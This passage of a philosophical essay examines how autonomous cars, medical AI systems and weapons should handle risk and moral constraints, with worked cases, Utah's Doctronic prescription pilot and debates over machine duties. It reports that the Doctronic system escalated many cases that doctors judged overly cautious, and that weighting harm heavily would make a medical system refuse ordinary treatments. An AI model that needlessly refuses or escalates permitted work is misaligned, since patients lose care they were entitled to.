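Buchak's default applies only when the chooser doesn't know the other person's attitude to risk, so a designer can avoid much of its downside by asking the person what their attitude is. Several philosophers have proposed letting owners adjust the ethical settings of their self-driving cars, and Thoma says that anyone who accepts such settings should accept adjustable risk settings too.

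How closely a machine's attitude to risk should match its user's depends on the machine's job. Rethink Priorities distinguishes a tool, which only has to get good results, from a representative, which acts in the user's name and so ought to act as the user would. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings for someone is a representative, and it will misrepresent a cautious person if it takes bold risks. Rethink Priorities found that people's general descriptions of themselves and their track records are more reliable evidence of their attitudes to risk than their choices between lotteries. It suggests sorting users into a few ready-made risk classes, which may work better than a finely tuned model of each user, even for a representative.

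Users can't have unlimited choice over a machine's attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities asks whether a company could responsibly offer a financial assistant that puts all of a user's money into lottery tickets. It also imagines a passenger who is extremely risk-averse about being late. A car serving this passenger might drive 30 miles an hour over the limit to have the best chance of arriving on time. A "cautious" setting is therefore useless or harmful unless it specifies which outcomes the car should be cautious about.

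Some philosophers want regulators to fix the settings for everyone. Thoma describes an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that free choice would leave everybody worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a selfish setting lowers the risk to a car's own passengers by 1 in a million per trip but adds 3 in a million to the risk that other road users share. Each owner is safer with the selfish setting, whatever the others choose. But if all of them choose it, each faces an extra risk of about 2 in a million on average, so a ban would make them all safer.

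Thoma points out that this argument doesn't cover her own cases. In those, one car's choice doesn't affect the risks other cars face, so a risk-averse owner gains nothing from a rule that makes every car risk-neutral. A regulator who wants such a rule has to justify it by its benefit to people outside the car. The regulator can use the survival figures to do this, since people who might be either the pedestrian or a passenger in the other car are safer if the car changes lanes.

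*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that these cars should have neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings. That may avoid some ugly rules about whom to sacrifice, but the software will still have an attitude to risk built into it. If it calculates a 0.3 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian, it still determines whether the car changes lanes. Lawmakers have been slow to address this. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, says that Germany led the world in regulating these cars with its 2021 Autonomous Driving Act, but refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

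It would be sensible to let users choose, within limits, how cautious a machine is with their own money, comfort and time, and to let public rules govern the risks it imposes on strangers. However, neither users' choices nor public rules would protect a fleet from a shared fault. If the software underestimates the speed of traffic from behind, every car will base its calculations on speeds that are too low, whichever setting its owner has chosen.

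## Harming, failing to help and consent in medical decisions

Unlike a civilian at risk from a weapon, a patient stands to benefit from taking the risk and can usually consent to it first. Both differences weaken the case for giving more weight to harm a machine causes than to harm it fails to prevent.

### What "first, do no harm" can require

Almost every treatment harms somebody. Vaccines occasionally cause severe reactions, and surgeons cut through healthy tissue to reach diseased tissue. A doctor who avoided every risk of harm could prescribe nothing, and an untreated infection can kill. Lazar reads the maxim "do no harm" as forbidding only harm on balance. Doctors can follow that rule, but it adds little to the instruction to weigh benefits against harms.

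Deontologists usually make a stronger claim, that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A driver who knocks down a cyclist does something worse than a passer-by who doesn't stop to help. But a doctor, unlike the passer-by, has taken on a duty of care. If a patient dies because the doctor never got round to prescribing an antibiotic, it is no defence that the doctor only let the patient die. A hospital still has this duty when it hands the prescribing to a machine.

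The distinction between harming and failing to help still matters in some medical decisions. The surgeon may not take the healthy patient's organs to save the five dying patients, even though the surgeon has a duty of care to them. A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses surgery, but may let her die of the disease. The first case involves using one patient to benefit others, and the second involves treating someone without permission. Giving a willing patient a drug for the patient's own good involves neither, so harm done and harm allowed should probably count about equally in that case.

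### A worked case

Suppose a medical system can give or withhold a drug that does 8 units of good if the patient is ill and 2 units of harm if not. Withholding it scores 0. If the patient is ill with probability p, treating has an expected value of

8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2

so a system that maximises expected value treats whenever p is above 0.20. If the designer counts harm done by the machine three times, treating scores 8p − 6(1 − p), and the break-even probability rises to 6/14, or 0.43.

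A patient with a 30 per cent chance of being ill falls between the two thresholds. Treatment is worth 1.0 on average, but the constrained machine withholds it. Over 1,000 such patients, it spares 700 people a harm of 2 and denies 300 people a benefit of 8, for a net loss of 1,000. No patient knows which group they are in, so on the evidence available each would do better without the extra weight meant to protect them.

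If drug companies and doctors tend to overestimate benefits, the designer should correct the estimate of the benefit instead of relying on the moral weight as a safety margin. The two approaches can give similar thresholds. If the true benefit were only 3, the right threshold would be 0.40, close to the constrained machine's. But a margin built into the moral weight would remain after better data had removed the need for it.

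The weight also makes the machine's choice depend on whether treatment has already begun. Suppose the drug is running through a drip, and the designer classes stopping it as doing harm and leaving it running as merely allowing harm. Stopping then scores 2(1 − p) − 24p, so the machine stops the drip only if p is below about 0.08. It would have started the drip only if p was above 0.43. Between those figures, it continues a drip that is already running but does not start a new one. It is hard to see why the treatment should differ when the patient's condition is the same. If the designer counts both stopping and continuing as things the machine does, the weights cancel and the threshold returns to 0.20.

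### Whether consent removes the extra weight

People can usually waive their right not to be harmed, which is why punching a boxer in a match doesn't violate his rights. If the extra weight on harming reflects that right, a patient's informed consent should remove it, lowering the threshold from 0.43 to 0.20.

However, consent covers only what the patient knew about. Someone who accepts the drug after hearing that there is a 30 per cent chance they need it has agreed to a gamble worth 1.0. If the system is badly calibrated and the true chance is 10 per cent, the gamble is worth −1.0, which is not what they agreed to. Real disclosures can leave out the risk of such errors. In Utah, Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions under a state pilot. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to tell users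 who runs the service, that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use their data and where to complain, but not how often the system makes mistakes. Users must receive this information before the system deals with their request.

Agreeing to a drug's side effects is also different from giving up compensation for carelessness. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

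Even full consent removes only the special objection to doing harm, and the harm itself still counts. When p is 0.10, the drug does more harm than good on average, and a clinician may properly decline to give it to a patient who begs for it. Refusal has much more force than consent. If a competent adult refuses at p = 0.90, the system must withhold the treatment, even though it is worth 7.0 on average. No benefit can outweigh such a refusal, so the designer should treat it as an absolute constraint.

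### Patients who can't consent

An unconscious patient can't consent to treatment. If only actual consent removed the extra weight, a system would need p to be above 0.43 before treating her, but only above 0.20 before treating a patient who consented. At p = 0.30, it would leave her untreated only because she was unconscious, and she would lose 1.0 in expectation. Emergency doctors instead treat unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree.

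The obvious substitute for her consent is the best evidence of what she would have wanted. Makins (2023) points out in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes* that advance directives carry significant legal weight even when the preferences in them seem unwise. If her directive rejects the drug, the system should treat that as a refusal of consent. If she left no directive, it is reasonable to assume she would accept a gamble in her favour, which puts the threshold back at 0.20.

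This assumption of consent is weaker than real consent, especially for treatments that people disagree about. Nearly everyone would want an antibiotic, but some people would refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and some would rather risk death than lose a leg. For treatments like transfusion and amputation, a system has more reason to wait until the patient wakes or a relative arrives, provided that waiting does little harm.

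### The patient's attitude to risk or the doctor's

Makins discusses a treatment decision with the same structure. A patient has either "examplitis", which is mostly harmless, or "caseopathy", which is severe and disabling. One treatment cures caseopathy but has unpleasant side effects for everyone who takes it. Makins gives no numbers, but the numbers from the worked case fit if the side effects score −2, untreated caseopathy −10 and untreated examplitis 0. Treating then gives a certain −2, while withholding treatment is a gamble between 0 and −10.

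The patient's attitude to risk changes the threshold considerably. The table uses Buchak's rule for a cautious patient and a bold one. In the table, q is the probability of avoiding the worst result.

| Rule | Treat when the chance of illness is above |
|---|---|
| Cautious patient, r(q) = q² | 0.11 |
| Expected value | 0.20 |
| Bold patient, r(q) = √q | 0.36 |
| Expected value, with harm by the machine counted three times | 0.43 |

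Caution on the patient's behalf and caution about doing harm can lead to opposite choices here, so a designer who set out to build a "cautious" medical system could choose a rule from either end of the table. Buchak's Risk Principle is to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk when nobody knows the patient's own. It would favour treating the unconscious woman at a 15 per cent chance of illness.

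Makins argues that doctors should follow the patient's attitude to risk. Doctors already defer to patients about how bad different outcomes would be, and Makins gives two reasons for this. Deferring respects patients' autonomy, and people's preferences are either part of what makes their lives go well or good evidence of it. Both reasons also apply to patients' preferences about risk. At present, treatment often reflects the doctor's attitude instead. Makins cites several studies in which doctors' own attitudes to risk affected their clinical decisions, so a patient's treatment may depend on which doctor they see.

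One objection comes from Buchak's own theory, in which an attitude to risk is a way of choosing means to ends, not a belief or a desire. Nobody expects a doctor to imitate how a patient makes decisions, such as by listing pros and cons or going with their gut. Makins also considers a patient who always plays safe but wishes she were braver. Copying her usual choices would give her a life she doesn't want. Makins answers both points by having doctors defer to the attitude to risk that patients endorse on reflection. Even if that attitude isn't a desire, people can have desires about which attitude to have.

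The refinement makes the view more plausible but much harder to apply. Critics have asked how a doctor could find out what a patient wants to want, and why the doctor should stop there instead of asking about still higher-order wants. They also suspect that it brings paternalism back, because a doctor could override a patient's stated choice by claiming that the patient wants to want something else. *Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk* (2023) adds that deference is especially problematic in mental health care. A severely depressed patient may be reckless with her life because she is ill, and even her view of her own recklessness may be a symptom. For most patients, a system should probably ask a direct question, accept the answer and let them change it.

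A third position is that the hospital should be risk-neutral, whatever the patient's or doctor's attitude to risk. A hospital makes thousands of these choices, and on Thoma's reasoning about repeated decisions, risk neutrality would give it the best total outcome. That argument is weaker for a hospital than for a fleet of cars, because when a cautious patient takes a drug at p = 0.15, the expected loss of 0.5 falls on that patient, who thinks the security is worth it. The argument is stronger when a patient's caution harms other people, as when unnecessary antibiotics breed resistant bacteria or a cautious patient occupies the last intensive-care bed.

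Diagnostic software often settles this question without anyone noticing. A program that reads mammograms may compute a 15 per cent probability of cancer, compare it with a fixed cut-off and report only "no recall". The cut-off depends on a judgement about how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy, and women reasonably disagree about that. The developer could instead show the probability to the doctor and patient, or ask patients about their values beforehand and adjust the cut-off for each. However, the wording of a questionnaire can change the answers, and many people have never thought about overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed them. The software also needs a default for patients who don't answer, but letting patients change it is clearly better than fixing it without telling them.

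Developers could at least make a model's values visible. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a proposal to test each model on cases where the decision depends on values and publish the results on a label. A label might show that a model's choices usually match those of most insurers but not those of most patients.

### Referral to a clinician

A machine that is unsure can also refer the patient to a clinician. This is often the best choice, but the delay reduces its value by some amount d. If the clinician always finds out whether the patient is ill and treats accordingly, referral is worth 8p − d.

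| Chance of illness | Treat | Withhold | Refer, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.5 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 5.0 | 0 | 4.6 |

With d at 1, referral is best when p is between 0.125 and 0.50. As the delay becomes more harmful, this range shrinks from both ends, and once d reaches 1.6 referral is never the best choice. The clinician's mistakes shrink it further. If the clinician is right about 90 per cent of ill patients and 90 per cent of healthy ones, referral at p = 0.30 is worth 1.02, almost exactly the same as treating at once.

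Giving triple weight to harm the machine causes makes it refer far more people. With a perfect clinician and d at 1, the constrained machine refers every patient with p between 0.125 and 0.83. If many patients fall in that range, the clinicians' queue grows and everyone waits longer, including those who most need to be seen. The designer has to count that delay as harm to the patients who wait, even though the machine did not treat them.

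### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before the patient notices, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, is an autonomous screening system that analyses photographs of the retina in an ordinary clinic. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. If the photographs are too poor to read, it gives no result. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first device to make such a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the images.

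Abràmoff and colleagues reported the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and the researchers could fully analyse the results of 819. The system referred 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease and wrongly told the other 25 to come back in a year. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 patients who didn't have more than mild disease and referred the other 65 unnecessarily. The trial's targets were 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity, so the system had to meet a slightly stricter standard for finding disease than for avoiding needless referrals. That makes sense because a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight, while a needless referral usually takes up an afternoon.

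An AI examination that misses 13 per cent of cases can still find more disease than referral to a specialist, because many patients never see the specialist. Wolf and colleagues compared completion rates in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), a randomised trial with 164 young people. Everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, but only 22 per cent of the control group, who were referred to an eye doctor, completed an examination within six months. If the adult accuracy figures held for these patients, the AI would find about 87 of every 100 cases, while even a flawless specialist would find about 22. A designer who insisted on a specialist to avoid the machine's errors would therefore leave far more disease undetected.

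In the worked case, if only 22 per cent of referred patients see the clinician, referral at p = 0.30 is worth at most 0.22 × 2.4, or about 0.53, roughly half the value of treating at once.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic's pilot, which began in January 2026, goes further than screening because the system can issue a prescription. It can renew a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what side effects the patient has had and what other medicines they take. If something looks wrong, it passes the case to a doctor.

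The main safeguard is a fixed list of about 190 drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. These exclusions work like absolute constraints. The system may not renew an opioid even if it assigns a very high probability to the patient needing one, and nobody has to calculate a probability of harm. A fixed list is much easier to check than a probability threshold, and patients can't get around it by changing their answers.

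Other drugs on the list carry serious risks whether a patient stops or continues taking them. A patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke, and one who keeps taking it after developing a stomach ulcer may bleed to death. In May 2026 the Utah office proposed that the system ask about bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned operations before each renewal of three such drugs, and send the patient to a doctor after any "yes". It also wanted a doctor to see these patients after about 90 days. It recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. By July the state had removed a drug of this kind, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

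Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked the state to halt the programme. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that they argued every refill needs a fresh assessment because patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. State officials replied in effect that refusing to renew also does harm. They cited an estimate linking about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking medicines as prescribed, and noted that a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The estimate covers every reason for missing medicines, including forgetfulness and cost. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and AI renewals could prevent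 only some of that.

Critics also wanted the system to renew a drug only after seeing the patient's full medical record. The office conceded that such records matter most in long-term illness, but recommended encouraging patients to share them instead of requiring it. By one estimate, 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so requiring full records would shut out many of the people the pilot could help most.

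After five months, the system had recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. A reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, and a second doctor reviewed the ones the first had questioned. At least one of the two doctors agreed with 97 per cent. The system escalated the other 28 per cent of cases, and doctors called 31 per cent of these escalations overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, that makes about nine overly cautious escalations and two renewal recommendations that neither doctor supported.

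The balance seems reasonable for a new system if a wrong renewal is much worse than an unnecessary conversation with a doctor. Utah officials described the overcaution as good in *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. Whether that would be wise depends on the extra cases it would approve, which are likely to be riskier than the average approval.

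The 97 per cent figure is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The second review could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each request on the information its AI had collected, so if the AI didn't ask about an ulcer, the reviewer might not learn of it. Yesil (2026) points out in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* that agreement with reviewers measures compliance with a protocol and doesn't prove that patients avoid harm.

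The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. But even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, by the usual statistical rule for zero events. The American College of Physicians wants the medical board to oppose renewals without a doctor until independent evidence shows they are safe and effective.

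Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Healthesystems says that in the second phase every decision for the next 1,000 patients will be reviewed after the drugs have gone out, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10 per cent sample. Utah has meanwhile approved a second pilot, limited to psychiatric drugs that aren't controlled substances. Yesil reports that by October other companies in the state's programme were moving into refills for chronic disease and first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no clinician has already decided that the patient should have the drug.

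### Learned treatment policies for sepsis

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must choose doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every few hours. Too little of either can starve the organs of oxygen, and too much can also kill. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), Komorowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose these doses. They trained it on records from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and tested it on about 79,000 more. The program sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 dose combinations every four hours. It earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died.

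This is a very pure form of the standard design, which penalizes a death from an overdose and a death from neglect equally. The researchers estimated that its policy would do better on average than the doctors had, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

The program treated none of these patients, however, so the researchers had to infer its performance from what happened when doctors made similar choices. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), by Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, explains why such inferences can easily be wrong. Doctors respond to things that the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks. If they give the highest doses to the patients who look worst, high doses will be associated with death, and a program may wrongly learn to avoid them. Similarly, mortality could have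 been low among patients whose treatment matched the program's advice because doctors and the program mostly agree about the easier patients.

The usable data also shrink quickly as the number of decisions grows. If a patient's treatment involves ten decisions, and the doctor has an even chance of matching the program's choice at each one, all ten will match for only one patient in 1,024. Records of 17,000 patients would then contain about 17 who received the program's full course of treatment, and a few unusual survivors among them could make a bad policy look excellent.

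In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor and colleagues checked the program directly for dangerous advice. They defined four kinds of hazardous dosing decision and found that the program made fewer of them than human doctors in three, with no significant difference in the fourth. They then retrained the program with rewards changed to discourage such decisions, and the new version was safer by their measure, with no loss in estimated performance. The penalty works as a constraint on particular kinds of act, and it covers hazards that doctors can recognise in advance. But the performance estimate still came from old records, so it can't show whether patients would live longer if doctors followed the program's advice. That would take a trial in which only some patients' doctors receive the advice.

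## Whether a duty can bind a machine or only its makers

The retrained sepsis program avoids hazardous doses because it loses points for them, and it has no concept of a duty to the patient. Much the same is true of a weapon that deletes "fire" from its list of options. This makes it hard to apply moral constraints to machines, because a constraint tells an agent what not to do, and whether an agent has violated it often depends on what the agent intended.

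The argument for applying constraints to people rather than to machines starts from the premise that violating someone's right means breaching a duty owed to them. Only an agent that can recognise duties has any, and current machines can't recognise them. So if anyone violates a person's rights when a weapon or a car kills, it must be the people who designed or deployed the machine.

### Agency without duties

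The philosopher Linda Eggert examines this argument in *Autonomised harming*, a paper about weapons and cars that decide for themselves whom to harm. She worries that a machine might act so independently that nobody could trace a death to a human breach of duty. Since the machine itself has no duties, nobody would seem to have violated the victim's rights.

One response is to call the pedestrian's death bad luck, like a lightning strike. Eggert finds this inadequate, because a pedestrian has a right not to be killed, and violating that right should have consequences such as a claim to compensation. Another response, which she takes from Judith Thomson, is that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Jeff McMahan objects that a falling boulder isn't subject to any moral constraint, so it can't violate one. Eggert suspects that Thomson's view would require a new category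 of agent that could breach duties but not meaningfully fulfil them.

Eggert thinks a moral agent must do more than behave as if it had duties, though an engineer might say that this is all a machine has to do. The agent must also see that a situation raises a moral question, reason about new cases, and care about getting the answer right. She compares a machine that only behaves as if it had duties to John Searle's Chinese room, where someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook.

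To keep the pedestrian safe, the car only has to behave as if it had duties. Eggert's requirement matters for the earlier decision about whether to give a machine the choice at all. She argues that we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can want to do the right thing, which is why we wouldn't appoint psychopaths as criminal judges. But she treats this as one reason among others, and leaves open how many lives a machine would have to save to outweigh it.

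If constraints depend on the agent, people might be able to evade them by using robots. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander off a footbridge into its path. Most people think pushing is wrong, and part of the explanation may be what the act shows about the person who pushes. A robot lacks whatever makes the act wrong in that way, so perhaps a robot would be permitted to push. Anyone who wanted the bystander pushed could then send a robot to do it.

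Eggert suggests basing the machine's rules on the rights of potential victims. A rule such as "never kill civilians" then makes sense whatever is going on inside the weapon. Lazar justifies k, the extra weight on harm that a machine does itself, by the agent's own special reason not to kill. If the machine has no such reason, the designer must justify k by the victim's right or by the reasons of the people who sent the machine.

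Her other proposals concern those people. She thinks autonomous weapons need stricter rules than soldiers do, because we partly excuse soldiers who act under duress or in confusion, and a robot has no such excuse. The conclusion is sensible, but the argument for it is a bit hasty, because an excuse doesn't make an act permissible. The rules for soldiers may already be just as strict. The argument does support giving the machine no allowance for panic.

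Eggert also separates compensation from blame. A company or an army can owe compensation because it caused a harm or benefited from the machine, even if nobody was at fault. Users might accept that liability in advance. She thinks being able to put wrongs right has value in itself, but that it would be fetishistic to prefer a world with more deaths just because somebody could answer for them.

### What each of the makers has to do

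Eggert says less about how to divide the makers' duties. Simpson and Müller (2016) divide them in *Just War and Robots' Killings* using the example of a bridge. A public authority sets the bridge's tolerance level, which is how reliable it must be. The engineer has to build to that level, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge rated for 5 tons and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years sweeps away a properly built bridge, there may be nobody to blame.

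They divide responsibility for a weapon in the same way. Regulators set the rate at which it may attack the wrong people, engineers build it to meet that rate, and commanders use it only in the conditions regulators assumed when they set the rate. If the permitted rate is one civilian for every 100 combatants and everyone has done their job, nobody is blameworthy for that one civilian's death.

Simpson and Müller's argument is partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime by an autonomous weapon. He reasoned that the designers couldn't predict what it would do, the commander didn't choose the crime, and punishing a robot makes no sense. Simpson and Müller compare the weapon to a child soldier, who may be too young to answer for a killing, though we still blame the adults who handed over the gun. The comparison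 is a good reply to Sparrow, but it makes a great deal depend on the regulator, because if the permitted failure rate is too high, engineers and commanders can do everything asked of them and civilians will still die.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that punishing a robot can make sense, because robots will make mistakes and a useful military robot should be able to interpret human blame and respond to it. That would be a good feature, but the sepsis program also changed its behaviour when its designers penalised it, and nobody thinks this gave it duties.

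### Killing the right person for no reason

Some philosophers think a machine does something wrong even when it kills a lawful target and the outcome is as good as possible. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, give two arguments. The first is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. The second would apply even to a machine that made no such mistakes.

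Imagine a racist who joins the army because a just war will let him kill people he hates. He obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Many of us would still be uneasy about sending him to fight, and Purves and colleagues think this is because soldiers should kill for the right reasons. If acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, an autonomous weapon doesn't kill for any reason, and in that respect it is like a soldier who feels nothing about killing.

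A missile has no reasons either, but the natural reply is that the person who fires it does, and that person chose the target. Purves and colleagues accept an uncomfortable consequence of this reply for landmines. An ordinary mine blows up whoever treads on it. An improved mine that could tell soldiers from children would be open to an objection that the ordinary one escapes, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. They add that sparing the children could outweigh this objection. It surely would, but then the objection probably wouldn't decide many real cases. It would matter mainly when people and machines made about the same number of mistakes.

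The argument is also weaker when applied to real soldiers, who sometimes kill out of hatred or revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. The comparison favours human soldiers only if they are ideal. The example of the racist soldier is a poor argument for human troops, since replacing him with a machine would leave one fewer person killing out of hatred.

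### What soldiers agree to

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, try to avoid this difficulty by asking what soldiers are entitled to from each other. On their account, people who enlist give up only their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who have given up the same right in return. They offer this exchange as a model of why soldiers on both sides may kill each other without wronging each other, not as a description of an actual agreement.

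Skerker and colleagues argue that one can give up such a right only to someone capable of bearing duties. Bearing duties requires appreciating what a human life is worth, which people learn from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die. A robot has no such projects or knowledge, so it can't bear duties. An officer who sends one therefore exceeds the permission they were given, like an accountant who passes a client's confidential papers to another firm, or an executive who lets a seven-year-old daughter take over a negotiation. It follows that every person an autonomous weapon targets is an illegitimate target, even an armed enemy in the middle of a battle.

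This answers the point about hateful soldiers, because the capacity to act for moral reasons is what counts, and a hateful soldier has it even if he never uses it. It also gives Skerker and colleagues a reply about long-distance killing. An officer who launches a missile from a submarine never sees the victims, but still chooses them and can think about what killing them means.

The line is less clear than this suggests. Suppose the officer's missile will search ten square kilometres of sea and hit any warship it finds. If the officer has targeted the crew of whichever ship it hits, then an officer who sends a drone to attack anyone in a particular trench seems to have targeted the soldiers there. If the officer hasn't targeted the crew, firing the missile breaks the agreement too. The important question seems to be how narrowly a person has fixed the targets. That is a reason to make commanders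 specify targets closely, but not much of a reason to object to the computer on board.

Skerker and colleagues consider a related dilemma. Either the weapon is too simple to follow the rules of war, in which case it is a tool and the officer does the killing, or it can follow them, in which case it may be enough of a moral agent to receive the soldier's permission. They reply that soldiers break the rules through factual mistakes and slow reactions as well as bad moral judgement, so a robot could do better than soldiers by making fewer factual mistakes and reacting faster, without understanding morality. This answers the second half of the dilemma but not the first, because a robot that understands nothing may simply be a very complicated tool. Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, but he admits in *Robots and respect* that his strongest argument works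 only if the robot itself does the killing.

The agreement between soldiers is supposed to benefit both sides, and if asked, a soldier who expected to surrender one day might well prefer an enemy machine that reliably detected surrender. Skerker and colleagues would answer that a benefit isn't enough, since only a moral equal can receive the right. Paul Scharre is more dismissive of the whole approach. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* quotes him as saying that no legal, ethical or historical tradition gives enemies a right to a dignified death in war.

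Skerker and colleagues offer their objection mainly to explain why so many people find killing by robots grotesque, and they don't claim that it outweighs the lives such weapons might save. The objection explains that reaction quite persuasively, but it looks like a weak reason to let more people die.

### Double effect and what "intend" means in a program

Intentions matter to constraints in another way. A tactical bomber destroys a weapons factory, knowing the blast will kill some civilians nearby. A terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to demoralise the enemy. Many people think only the terror bomber does wrong. The doctrine of double effect explains this by allowing an act with a bad effect if the act isn't wrong in itself, the agent doesn't intend the bad effect, the bad effect isn't the means to the good one, and the good is large enough to justify the harm.

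Eggert points out that this is hard to apply to a machine. If an autonomous weapon destroys a factory and kills civilians, we can't tell from the wreckage alone which it was aiming at.

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) turned the doctrine into conditions that a theorem prover can check. They tested it on two cases in which a trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a person in front of it. Each death counts as −1, and the net gain has to exceed 0.5.

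| Condition | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| The act isn't forbidden | Met | Met |
| The net gain is above 0.5 | Met | Met |
| The agent intends a good effect | Met | Met |
| The agent intends no bad effect | Met | Met |
| The harm isn't a means to the good | Met | Not met |

To check the last condition, the program removes all its information about the person who would die and works out whether the other two still survive. In the side-track case they do, because the trolley turns onto the side track whether or not anyone is there. If the agent would push someone onto the main track, removing that person leaves nothing to stop the trolley and the two die, so the harm to the person pushed is a means. This test avoids the old objection that the pusher needs only the victim's body, not the victim's death, to stop the trolley.

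"Intend" has a minimal meaning in this system. If the agent knows what situation it is in, has an obligation in that situation, and believes it has that obligation, the program infers that it intends to fulfil it. In the trolley cases, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote in an obligation to save the two people but none to kill the third. The program therefore couldn't prove that the agent intended the third person's death, and the lack of a proof is enough to meet the condition that the death not be intended. The intention conditions give the same result for switching and pushing, so only a test about causes distinguishes the two. This helps anyone who doubts that machines have intentions, since a designer can apply the causal test without settling whether they do.

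However, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the test gives odd results when the same object is involved in both effects, as when someone breaks a window with a bat. Such cases are common in medicine. For example, a drug might cure a patient's infection but damage her hearing before the cure is complete. If everything about the patient is removed, there is no cure, so the test would seem to count her hearing loss as the means of curing her. A medical system built on this test would refuse many ordinary treatments.

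The program has other gaps that matter as much for real machines. It doesn't handle probabilities, though *Strength Factors* (2017) later added a system for uncertainty to this family of logics. It also needs access to the machine's goals. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. The cars have the same options and the same utilities, but only one satisfies the doctrine. An inspector can look up the goal in a planning program that states it explicitly, but would have to ask a black-box machine for its goal and rely on an answer that might be false.

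### When the designer knows that someone will die

A duty not to kill seems to apply quite differently to a car on one trip than to the company that released it. Suppose a car has a 1 in 50 million chance of killing someone on each trip. No single trip seems wrong. But if the fleet will make 500 million trips a year, the company knows before it releases any cars that it should expect ten deaths a year and that at least one is almost certain.

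Contractualists disagree about what it takes to justify the cars. On the *ex ante* view, which considers each person's prospects beforehand, everyone has reason to accept the cars if they make everyone safer. On the *ex post* view, the company has to justify itself to the people its cars actually kill. Their loss is far greater than anyone's loss from a slower journey, so on a simple version of this view nobody could drive at all. *The Luckless and the Doomed* acknowledges that the *ex post* view seems to prohibit many valuable activities, but defends it as a viable position.

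Simpson and Müller take the *ex ante* side. They adapt an example from James Lenman in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
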